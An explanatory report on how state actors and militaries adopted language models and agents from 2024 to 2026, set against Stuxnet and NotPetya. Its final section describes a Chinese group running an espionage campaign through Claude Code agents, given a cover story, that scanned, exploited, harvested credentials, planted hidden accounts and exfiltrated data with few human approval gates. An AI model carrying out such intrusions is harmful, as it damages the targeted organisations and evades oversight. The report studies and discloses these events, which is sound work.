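# General-purpose language-model agents in state cyber and military operations, 2024–2026

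## Narrow state systems and the case for bounded harm

States have used software to spy on and sabotage one another for decades, and armed forces have used artificial intelligence to sort what their sensors collect. Until about 2024 nearly all of these programs were narrow, meaning that engineers built each one for a single task. Since then governments, and hacking groups that work for them, have begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same language model can plan a job, operate other software and work through many steps in an espionage campaign, a military staff office or an accounting firm. The older programs were sometimes dangerous, but their narrowness gave people reason to expect the harm to be limited.

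### Models, agents and mandates

A *narrow system* is software or AI built for one task, whose possible actions its engineers can list in advance. Spam filters and programs that count vehicles in drone video are narrow systems. A *general-purpose model* is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks without being rebuilt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI by the same breadth. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is *open-weight* if its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that anyone on the internet can download and then run without the developer's knowledge.

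*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging such systems, reports a disagreement over how to classify their breadth. Morris and colleagues sort systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth comes in degrees and propose five levels, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task a human can. Their objection is fair, but state systems from before 2024 were so limited in breadth that either scheme would class them as narrow.

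A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model plans, calls tools, reads the results and decides the next step. Tools are functions that fetch information, such as the contents of an email, or change something outside the model, such as a bank balance. The software that runs this loop is the *agent framework*, or harness. It also runs the tools, keeps records and, in larger set-ups, coordinates several agents.

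*Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, gives the harmless example of a user who asks an agent to make the bank transfer that she emailed Alice about. The framework might first send the model a block of text, called its context, which contains the user's request and the history of earlier steps, empty at this point. The model responds with a tool call to search the mailbox for messages to Alice that mention a transfer. The framework, not the model, runs the search, finds an email with a sum and an account number, and adds it to the history, which completes one turn of the loop. On the next turn, the model receives the request along with the email and responds with a call to the bank's transfer function. On the third, it receives the bank's confirmation and reports that the task is complete. The model produced this sequence of steps from the request rather than following one written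 by a programmer, and a different request would have led to a different sequence with the same tools.

The *mandate* is what the operator has authorised: the targets, the actions and the limits. Here it covers one payment of one sum to one account. If the agent found an unpaid electricity bill in the mailbox and paid that too, it would have taken an *out-of-scope action*, even if the operator welcomed it. The tools would not have prevented the payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. An action space can easily be wider than a mandate. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses this distinction in a five-level scheme that grades what an organisation authorises an agent to do separately from what the agent is technically able to do.

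An *approval gate* is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to authorise the next step. A cautious designer would put one before the transfer and none before the mailbox search. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, examines which actions need the user's approval, whether one approval covers all later actions, and whether the user can withdraw it. The Singapore Consensus includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats independence as a design decision that developers can vary without changing the model or its abilities. The second view is more useful for military and intelligence work, where the same agent may wait for approval at every step in one office and run unattended in another.

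### Why people expected the harm to stay bounded

*Bounded harm* is the assumption that the worst damage a system can do is limited, and that its users know roughly how large it is in advance. Perkovich and Levite, in the conclusion to a Carnegie Endowment volume on cyber conflict, regard the ability to foresee and tailor effects as critical in military and covert operations, partly because an attacker needs to be confident in the result and to avoid collateral damage. Three properties of a narrow system's software support the assumption.

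One limit on the harm a narrow system can do is a list of actions fixed in code. Programmers write every operation the system can perform, and anyone with the code and enough patience can identify them all. The system cannot do anything else until somebody changes the program. The worst it can do is therefore the most harmful action on the list, repeated as often as the program allows.

Another way to limit harm is to build in a fixed test for the right target. Before the program does damage, it compares its surroundings with a stored description, such as a type of machine or a network address. If they don't match, it does nothing. Such a test requires a lot of spying, because the attackers have to know what the target looks like from the inside. In a study of American cyberattack capabilities, the US National Academies judged that a successful cyberattack usually requires more intelligence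 than a conventional attack.

Narrow systems also have no skills outside one domain. Code that changes the speed of a motor cannot write a convincing email, and an image classifier cannot empty a bank account. If such a system fails or an enemy captures it, the damage is limited to one kind, and defenders know which specialists to call.

All of this limits what the program does, but not the consequences. In the National Academies' comparison, direct effects usually matter more than indirect ones in a conventional attack, while the reverse is usually true in a cyberattack. A program may be able only to erase hard disks, but the harm depends on whether those disks belong to a games shop or a container port. Two state operations, seven years apart, seriously challenge the three grounds for expecting bounded harm.

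### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) built to damage machinery. Langner's *Stuxnet analysis* describes it as an attack on one specific target, the Iranian nuclear programme. It broke centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Much of what is publicly known about how it worked comes from the security company Symantec, whose researchers Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien analysed it in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011).

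The target computers probably had no internet connection, so the attackers could not rely on controlling the worm remotely during the sabotage. They built everything it needed into the program itself. The worm spread through USB sticks and local networks, using four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, until it reached a computer running Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program industrial controllers. There it replaced the library of functions that Step 7 uses to communicate with a controller. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the library's 109 functions through unchanged. It intercepted calls to the other 16, including those for reading and writing the controller's code, so an engineer who inspected an infected controller would see nothing wrong.

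The code then checked that the controller was a particular Siemens model with a particular communications module. The controller's configuration also had to show at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, made by Fararo Paya of Tehran, Vacon of Finland, or both. If these conditions were met, the code monitored the motors, which its developers expected to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, and gathered readings for about 13 days before going further. Over successive rounds, it then set the maximum frequency of the Vacon converters to 1,410 hertz, 2 hertz and 1,064 hertz, waiting almost 27 days before each new round.

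This target test was very strict, and it worked. By 29 September 2010 Symantec's data showed about 100,000 infected computers, but the sabotage code posed no threat to nearly all of them because they controlled no such row of converters. The other two grounds also held up fairly well. Symantec's researchers could establish what the worm did by working through the numbered functions in its main file. Another attack routine, for a different family of Siemens controllers, appeared to be disabled or unfinished, and the worm could not attack other makes of controller. However, Stuxnet could download new code from a server, and copies on the same local network updated each other, so its list of actions was fixed only for a given version and people could add to it.

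Symantec saw machines infected with Stuxnet connect from more than 155 countries, with about 60% of the infected computers in Iran. From the samples it recovered, it traced some 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The worm had built-in limits on its spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection, and the code was set to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. These limits did not confine it to its targets. The 12,000 infections covered 1,800 different network domains, and Symantec concluded that the worm had got out through the targets' partner organisations. The expiry date fell two years after the worm's discovery, by which time researchers across the world had copies to study.

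Stuxnet was programmed both to copy itself and to sabotage equipment, but its strict test applied only to the sabotage. It could copy itself to any Windows machine with the right flaws. Symantec called the extra infections probable "collateral damage". War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, recorded the resulting alarm and the suggestion that offensive cyber operations are "difficult, if not impossible, to control". That goes too far for Stuxnet's physical damage, which stayed where its developers wanted it, but it is a reasonable description of the program itself, which they could no longer recall.

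### NotPetya

NotPetya, released in June 2017, was also a worm, but much less discriminating. According to Smarter MSP, a trade site for IT service firms, Russian intelligence officers broke into the servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting package widely used in Ukraine, and sent the worm out as a software update. It then used EternalBlue, an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, to enter Windows machines that lacked a Microsoft patch. It also used Mimikatz, a program from 2011, to read users' passwords from a computer's memory. Those passwords could let it into patched machines too, so one unpatched computer could endanger an otherwise well-maintained network.

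NotPetya looked to its victims like ransomware, criminal software that locks a computer's data and demands payment. Analysts soon suspected a different purpose. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) reports that the American and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018. The malware spread beyond Ukraine within hours, and Craig Williams of Cisco's security division called it the fastest-spreading his team had seen, according to InsideHook. The victims named in an extract in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* include hospitals in Pennsylvania, a chocolate factory in Tasmania, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

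The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than 10 billion dollars. The figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed for WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). Xanni (2018) reproduces the passage on a personal blog. The estimate is one government's round total and could be off by billions without changing the lesson.

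By the definition above, NotPetya was narrow. It performed only a few actions: stealing passwords, copying itself and making computers unusable. Its skills were also confined to Windows computers on company networks, so it could not have interfered with a centrifuge. Yet neither limit put a useful ceiling on the harm. Disabling one computer does modest damage, but the worm repeated this on every machine it could reach, and shipping, medicine and parcel delivery all depend on Windows computers. In June 2017, someone with the complete code could have listed everything the worm would do and still had no way to predict 10 billion dollars in damage.

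NotPetya had no meaningful test of whether an infected machine was an intended target before damaging it, such as Stuxnet's check for 33 frequency converters. Spreading the worm through the accounting software M.E.Doc aimed it at organisations that kept their books in Ukraine, but a multinational with one office there could carry it to all its other offices.

Building a system for one task does not supply a target test. Somebody has to want one, gather the intelligence for it and write it, and in Stuxnet's case even that effort covered only half of what the worm did. Authors who do not mind hurting bystanders can leave the test out, and an outsider cannot easily tell carelessness from intent. The harm may therefore partly reflect reckless authors rather than narrow software, but accepting that explanation means giving up much of the case for bounded harm, because the limit then depends on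 what authors choose to build and not on the system being narrow.

### Autonomy built for one task

Both worms followed scripts, though elaborate ones. Meanwhile, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) was paying for software that worked out its own moves within a single task. On 4 August 2016 its research agency, DARPA, held the final of a hacking tournament for machines in Las Vegas, with seven teams left of the more than 100 that had entered. According to DARPA's programme page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, each team's system looked for flaws in software on a purpose-built network with no outside connection, and earned points for protecting its computers, finding weaknesses and keeping programs running. The organisers had written the software for the contest, so no one had analysed it before. DARPA's *“Mayhem”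 Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) explains that the machines had to find and patch flaws within seconds, a job that usually took people months. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, even though TechBeacon reported that it crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the contest.

The designers of these systems could list the kinds of action in advance (finding, exploiting and patching flaws) but not the particular attacks, because the machines derived each one from unfamiliar code. The list of actions was therefore a weaker guarantee than it had been for Stuxnet, and DARPA compensated by controlling the environment. The contest ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA described as "incompatible with any other software in the world", so an attack that worked there would have had nothing to run on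 elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) notes that DECREE had only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Ordinary systems have hundreds. This simplification made the contest safe and manageable, but such machines were still far from being able to attack or defend a real office network.

Project Maven brought narrow AI into war. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). Its first assignment was to develop computer vision software that would detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State and alert an analyst. The Pentagon deliberately started small. According to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, outside experts had advised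 it to begin with a narrowly defined problem in which no lives were at stake and occasional failure would not be disastrous. Analysts were then spending their days counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* gives the project's initial scope as 38 classes of object. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The software put labels on pictures. A wrong label might mislead an analyst, but the error went no further unless a person acted on it.

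Maven's harm was therefore limited partly by the model and partly by how the Pentagon used it. Allen saw that this use could easily change. He wrote that the stakes are low while software counts cars, but that the same drone footage can help determine whether someone is taking part in hostilities and is therefore open to attack. The same classifier, with the same error rate, would be much more dangerous if used for that purpose.

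Changing what Maven's software could recognise was harder than changing what people used it for. It could recognise 38 classes of object, and adding another required people to label images of it by hand. They labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, a little over six months after the project started, which was very fast for a defence programme. Allen expected every successor in the department to need its own large store of labelled data.

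## 2024 and 2025: from banned uses to contracts for agents

Project Maven's team needed months of work and many labelled images to train software for one new task. Without any such preparation, anyone with an account can ask the same language model to explain a radar system, repair a script and write to a stranger in good English. Hacking groups working for states tried out language models while defence ministries were still studying them, and one of the first detailed public accounts of this use dates from February 2024.

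### Five hacking groups with chatbot accounts

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published companion reports on five *state-linked* groups, meaning groups that a named company or government attributes to a state. Microsoft names such groups after weather, with one word for each country. It was then tracking more than 300 hostile actors, including 160 state actors. Microsoft spotted the five groups' activity on infrastructure it already associated with known groups and passed the details to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that the company closed the accounts. Several of the five groups wanted help with phishing, which means sending emails that trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

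| Group | Microsoft's attribution | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting phishing emails; understanding published software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, with a probable link to the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website; code; ways to evade antivirus software |
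| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation; commands for use after a break-in |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and notable people; correcting code; ways to hide a running program |

Most of this is ordinary office work with a hostile purpose. One of the flaws Emerald Sleet asked about dated from 2022 and was public knowledge. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine, and when that group asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined to write it. Neither company had seen what Microsoft called "particularly novel or unique" techniques, and they found no significant attack that relied on the models they were monitoring. OpenAI added that this matched earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4, its best model at the time, helped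 attackers do little that they couldn't already do with public, non-AI tools.

Both companies had an interest in that conclusion, since OpenAI sold the models and Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI. Their method could also find only groups that Microsoft already knew, on services that the two companies could monitor, so it would have missed a group running an open-weight model on its own computers. Microsoft described the five groups as a sample. But the details in the reports fit the modest conclusion well. In every case a person typed a question, read the answer and did the rest. The models were not yet acting as agents, and a model that only answers questions cannot exceed its mandate by attacking the wrong computer.

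Five groups with interests ranging from satellites and radar to prominent feminists used the same commercial product, which was not built for espionage. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently from China, who had used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American laboratory in connection with what looked like a surveillance operation. They had also used the models to produce anti-American articles in Spanish.

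### How the laboratories changed their rules

On 10 January 2024, five weeks before the February report, OpenAI dropped its ban on military customers. Its usage policies had prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new text kept a rule against using the service to harm oneself or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the removal of the words "military and warfare".

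OpenAI first presented the change as part of a rewrite for clarity. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, then said the company wanted to take on some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Verdict quotes the company as unsure whether the old "military" wording would have allowed this. That doubt was reasonable because DARPA is a military agency, but OpenAI could have resolved it with an exception for defensive cybersecurity instead of removing the whole category.

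The old rule depended largely on who the customer was, which is fairly easy to check, whereas the new one depended on what the customer did with the model. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not directly help develop weapons. She thought that distinction was disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. The Intercept conceded that nothing OpenAI then sold could plausibly kill anyone directly.

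Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but their terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that Chinese military researchers had used a Llama model anyway. In a June paper, six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had described how they turned Llama into ChatBIT, a tool intended to gather and process intelligence and provide information for operational decisions.

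They did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little computation and that Chinese military researchers have applied to Llama. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the method leaves *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a typical size in a model with 13 billion parameters, it holds about 26 million numbers. With *r* set to 8, *B* and *A* together hold about 82,000, or 0.3% as many. The model keeps its general abilities and learns the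 new vocabulary with a small fraction of the computation needed to train it again.

The published results suggest that ChatBIT was a useful reference tool, but they fall well short of showing that it could advise a commander. Pomfret and Pang report that it beat some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung identifies the model in the comparison as Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, so the 90% figure refers to Vicuna rather than ChatBIT. The tests, called BLEU and ROUGE, mostly measure how far a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, which gave ChatBIT an advantage on military questions because it was trained on military dialogue. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. The researchers did not disclose whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

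Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT amounted to much. Its developers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (fragments of words) that developers use to train most such models. But her comparison mixes training a model from scratch with specialising an existing one. Meta had already paid for Llama's initial training, so the Chinese team started with a model that could summarise, translate and write code. The team specialised it with fewer records than the number of images Project Maven's team had needed for its first classifier.

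Other Chinese researchers used the same model family for different tasks. Two at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help train a program for jamming enemy radar. The language model chose the broad settings, and a second program adjusted them from moment to moment. In simulation this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%, according to Cheung. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using it to make decisions for simulated troops in training exercises, and police in Zhejiang province were studying models of this kind for sorting incident reports. These were papers and experiments, but they show how little work it takes to move a general model from one military job to another.

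Meta called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised, but it had few means of enforcing its terms because ChatBIT's developers had their own copy of its model and no accounts that Meta could close. OpenAI could close Forest Blizzard's accounts because the group had been sending its questions to OpenAI's computers.

Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors three days after the Reuters report; Fortune (2024) confirms the date. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partner companies and described some of their projects. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fourteen partnerships would be hard to arrange in three days, although the timing makes the announcement look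 like a reply to the ChatBIT story. Clegg argued that China was building its own open models, that one standard would probably spread around the world, and that it should be American. Mobile World Live reported that Meta made the same offer to agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The general ban stayed in the terms for everyone else, including the Chinese researchers who had already violated it.

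On 7 November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's data platform. Palantir is a contractor that sells analysis software to governments. Amazon supplied the cloud service, and the system ran at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's accreditation for cloud services that hold information classified up to secret. The companies listed uses such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials decide quickly, and promised that officials would keep their authority to decide.

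OpenAI had rewritten its general rule, whereas Anthropic made exceptions for chosen customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector* quotes terms that allowed Claude to be used for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" and for warning of possible military activities. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) still barred even those customers from using Claude to design or use weapons, conduct domestic surveillance or carry out malicious cyber operations, though "malicious" leaves much open to interpretation. A briefing by the law firm Goodwin (2026) lists operational planning and cyber operations among the government's uses of Claude up to the end of February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over such limits.

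By December OpenAI was working on air defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of military drones and sensors, would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". The companies' release, carried by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), presented this as protection for American and allied personnel. OpenAI's rule against developing or using weapons still applied. But software that helps respond to an attacking drone is hard to separate from whatever shoots the drone down, which makes the partnership an example of what Suchman had objected to less than a year earlier.

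### The Pentagon's awards of 2025

In 2024, agencies had mostly gained access to models through other companies' software. In June 2025 the Pentagon began contracting directly with the laboratories for agents. OpenAI received the first award on 16 June. According to the US Department of Defense notice, it was worth 200 million dollars and was for developing prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" usually means administration). On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. News reports put the total for the four companies at 800 million dollars.

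That sum is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon could pay under the agreements as announced. The Pentagon legally commits, or obligates, money before paying it. When it made the OpenAI award, it obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of that award's ceiling. HigherGov, a commercial tracker of procurement records, shows the same amount for Anthropic.

The gap had not closed by the following spring. HigherGov's entry for the OpenAI agreement, last modified on 31 March 2026, lists total obligations of 2 million dollars and an end date extended by a year, to June 2027. The potential value had risen by one dollar since the award. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had contrasted the award's short schedule with big defence IT contracts that advertise huge sums and guarantee only a small share of them. On the available record, the OpenAI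 award was similar, with only a small share of its potential value obligated.

A tracker can lag behind the department's decisions, and the Pentagon also buys AI through other agreements. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a 3.5 million dollar agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists the full amount as obligated, so this agreement had more money obligated than the larger, better-known one.

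Legally, each award was a *prototype other transaction agreement*. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a binding instrument for funding research and prototypes that is exempt from some of the regulations on ordinary contracts. A prototype is built to test whether something works, whereas a fielded system is one that units have received for regular use and begun to rely on. OpenAI called its award a "pilot program" to help the department "identify and prototype" uses for frontier AI, which suggests that the two sides had not yet settled on the uses. DefenseScoop found little detail in the official notice either. The awards are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in mid-2025, but they do little to show that agents were already doing its work.

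The department was further along in deploying general-purpose models without that autonomy. In the same announcement, CDAO described giving the combatant commands and the Joint Staff access to generative AI through an Army service, and embedding models in several of the department's data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. The department-wide platform GenAI.mil and the AI strategy of January 2026 later greatly expanded the use of these models.

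CDAO said that the four companies would help to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", but did not specify the areas in its announcement. A supply office, for example, might ask a model to summarise a shortage of spare parts, or ask an agent to search the stock records, choose a supplier, and fill in and send the order. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the military had already tried agents on staff work of this kind. The military severely restricted, but did not prohibit, projects that would let software use lethal force without a person's authorisation.

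### What buyers gained and what they gave up

The official reason for buying from these companies was speed. CDAO called its policy a "commercial-first approach", and its head, Doug Matty, expected existing commercial products to speed up the use of AI in warfighting, intelligence and administration. A general-purpose model could already attempt jobs in all three areas, though unevenly, whereas for bespoke systems the department would have had to specify each job, pay a contractor to build the software and, if Maven was any guide, assemble new training data each time.

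The technology was also cheap for the Pentagon, because other customers had paid for most of it. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI reported about 10 billion dollars in annualised revenue in June 2025 and had raised 40 billion from investors that March. Even if the Pentagon paid the full 800 million, it would add only modestly to the funding of products that banks, programmers and students already supported. No defence contractor could have built a language model of similar quality for the Pentagon alone at anything near that price.

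The Pentagon also has enormous quantities of text in no consistent format, including emails, contracts, field manuals and regulations. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had used generative AI to draft acquisition documents and to turn presidential orders on military aid to Ukraine into entries in the system that tracks which equipment to send. An engineer could build a narrow tool for either job, but there are a great many such jobs, and most are too small to justify a programme of their own.

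Vendors also cited civilian results when selling to governments. When Palantir announced its arrangement with Anthropic, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said an American insurer had used 78 agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and he offered governments the same advantage. The example supports the claim that the software can handle long administrative procedures. It is much weaker evidence about military planning, where an opponent is trying to mislead the system and mistakes can do more harm than they would in underwriting.

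Buyers gave up the ability to know in advance what the software would do. Maven's first classifier could attach one of 38 labels to an object in a video. A language model can produce practically any text, and a framework that connects it to tools turns that text into actions. Stuxnet's code included a test for 33 frequency converters. The corresponding limit on the OpenAI award was the company's statement to Breaking Defense that all uses had to follow its policies, including the ban on developing or using weapons. Such a rule restricts the customer without changing the model's abilities, so somebody has to notice a violation and be willing to act on it.

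The models also sometimes produce confident but false statements, an error known as hallucination. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that most available AI products were not yet "technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles. Task Force Lima, a study group the Pentagon had set up that summer, endorsed the technology with extensive safeguards after almost 18 months. In its guidance of late 2024, the Marine Corps told users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

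The Pentagon's rule of thumb is sensible for a summary but much harder to follow with agents, which the department moved towards in its 2025 contracts. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, and verifying each one takes most of the time the agent was supposed to save. If people verify only the last step, an early error may already have led to an order, a message or a changed record.

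General models can also go wrong in ways that their developers do not anticipate, including ways that no one would think to test for in a program that only counts vehicles. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out that the award to xAI came shortly after its chatbot Grok had made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, had warned in 2024 that the models' inaccuracy would make military operations imprecise and put civilians at risk. The AI Now Institute republished an interview about the 2025 awards in which she objected that the Pentagon was treating commercial popularity as a substitute for assessment. She argued that independent checks of a supplier's claims have always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Khlaaf accepted that some research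 projects do not need a formal risk assessment before they begin, but thought this a poor excuse for prototypes that the Pentagon itself described as addressing critical national security challenges. The argument for skipping an assessment has some merit for 2 million dollars' worth of experiments, but much less for the models already running inside the Maven Smart System.

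## Autumn 2025: the espionage campaign run largely by Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, two months after the Pentagon's award to Anthropic for prototype agents, the company's staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a commercial agent for programmers that writes code, runs it and reads the results. They discovered that hackers had built a working system of agents from the company's software. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's full account, published on 13 November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

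The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give an exact number or name any victims. Some coverage confused attempts with successes. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches. The successful intrusions gave the group access to major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes this was the first documented case of an agent breaking into such valuable targets, and the first of a large cyberattack running mostly without human intervention.

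Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress on 17 December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Its investigators spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as they found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. The hackers therefore had up to two weeks undisturbed, and perhaps a little longer on accounts that the investigators had not yet found.

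### Operators, framework and agents

Human operators ran the campaign through an agent framework they had written. An operator entered a target and started the framework, which sent tasks to many instances of Claude, stored their results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. One instance could map a network while another tested a stolen password. Claude used other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools.

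Anthropic's account is unclear about how much of the planning Claude did. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks and passes them to sub-agents, which are other instances of Claude. In the next, "orchestration logic" in the framework tracks the attack and manages its phases, and Claude carries out specific technical instructions. Both could be true if Claude planned the work within each phase and ordinary code decided when to start another, but Anthropic does not say so, which makes it hard to know how much of the judgement came from the model.

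Anthropic divides each attack into six phases. *Credentials* are usernames, passwords and the digital keys that serve the same purpose.

| Phase | What people decided | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Which organisations to attack, and what cover story to give Claude | Very little |
| 2. Reconnaissance | The general direction | Mapped several targets' systems at once, kept separate records for each, and picked out valuable databases |
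| 3. Finding a way in | Whether to go ahead with the break-in | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, reported to the operator and, once approved, broke in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Whether to use the stolen credentials, at least on sensitive systems | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened and explored the systems behind them |
| 5. Collecting data | Which data to take and keep | Searched databases, extracted their contents and sorted them by intelligence value |
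| 6. Documentation | What to do next | Recorded the systems found, the credentials and data stolen, and the methods used |

Claude worked most independently in the fifth phase. Without detailed instructions, it searched one technology company's databases, identified proprietary information and ranked its findings by their value to an intelligence service. People usually take a long time to sort stolen files this way because they have to read them.

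Claude's notes also let an operator resume an attack days later without reconstructing what had happened, or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted, so some of the intrusions may have outlasted the accounts used to start them.

### Where the approval gates stood

The operators kept three kinds of decision for themselves: whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic put the number of decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checks Claude's output or sends it back for more work.

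The timing of human approval matters as much as its frequency. In Anthropic's worked example of a break-in, Claude scans the target, finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it and confirms from the target's response that the code works before any human acts. Claude had apparently run a small attack before anyone approved the main one. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's list of the target's systems before Claude started testing them for weaknesses. The operators may have worked differently on different targets, or the published example may leave out a step.

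In a second example, in which Claude takes data from a database, the operator's approval comes even later. Claude logs in with stolen credentials, copies account details, creates a hidden account for future access, downloads the results, sorts them and writes a summary. The operator then reviews the findings and approves the "final exfiltration targets" (exfiltration is taking data out of the victim's network). If the order in the example is right, Claude had already downloaded the data by then, so the operator was mostly deciding what to keep, and the approval step did not protect the victim.

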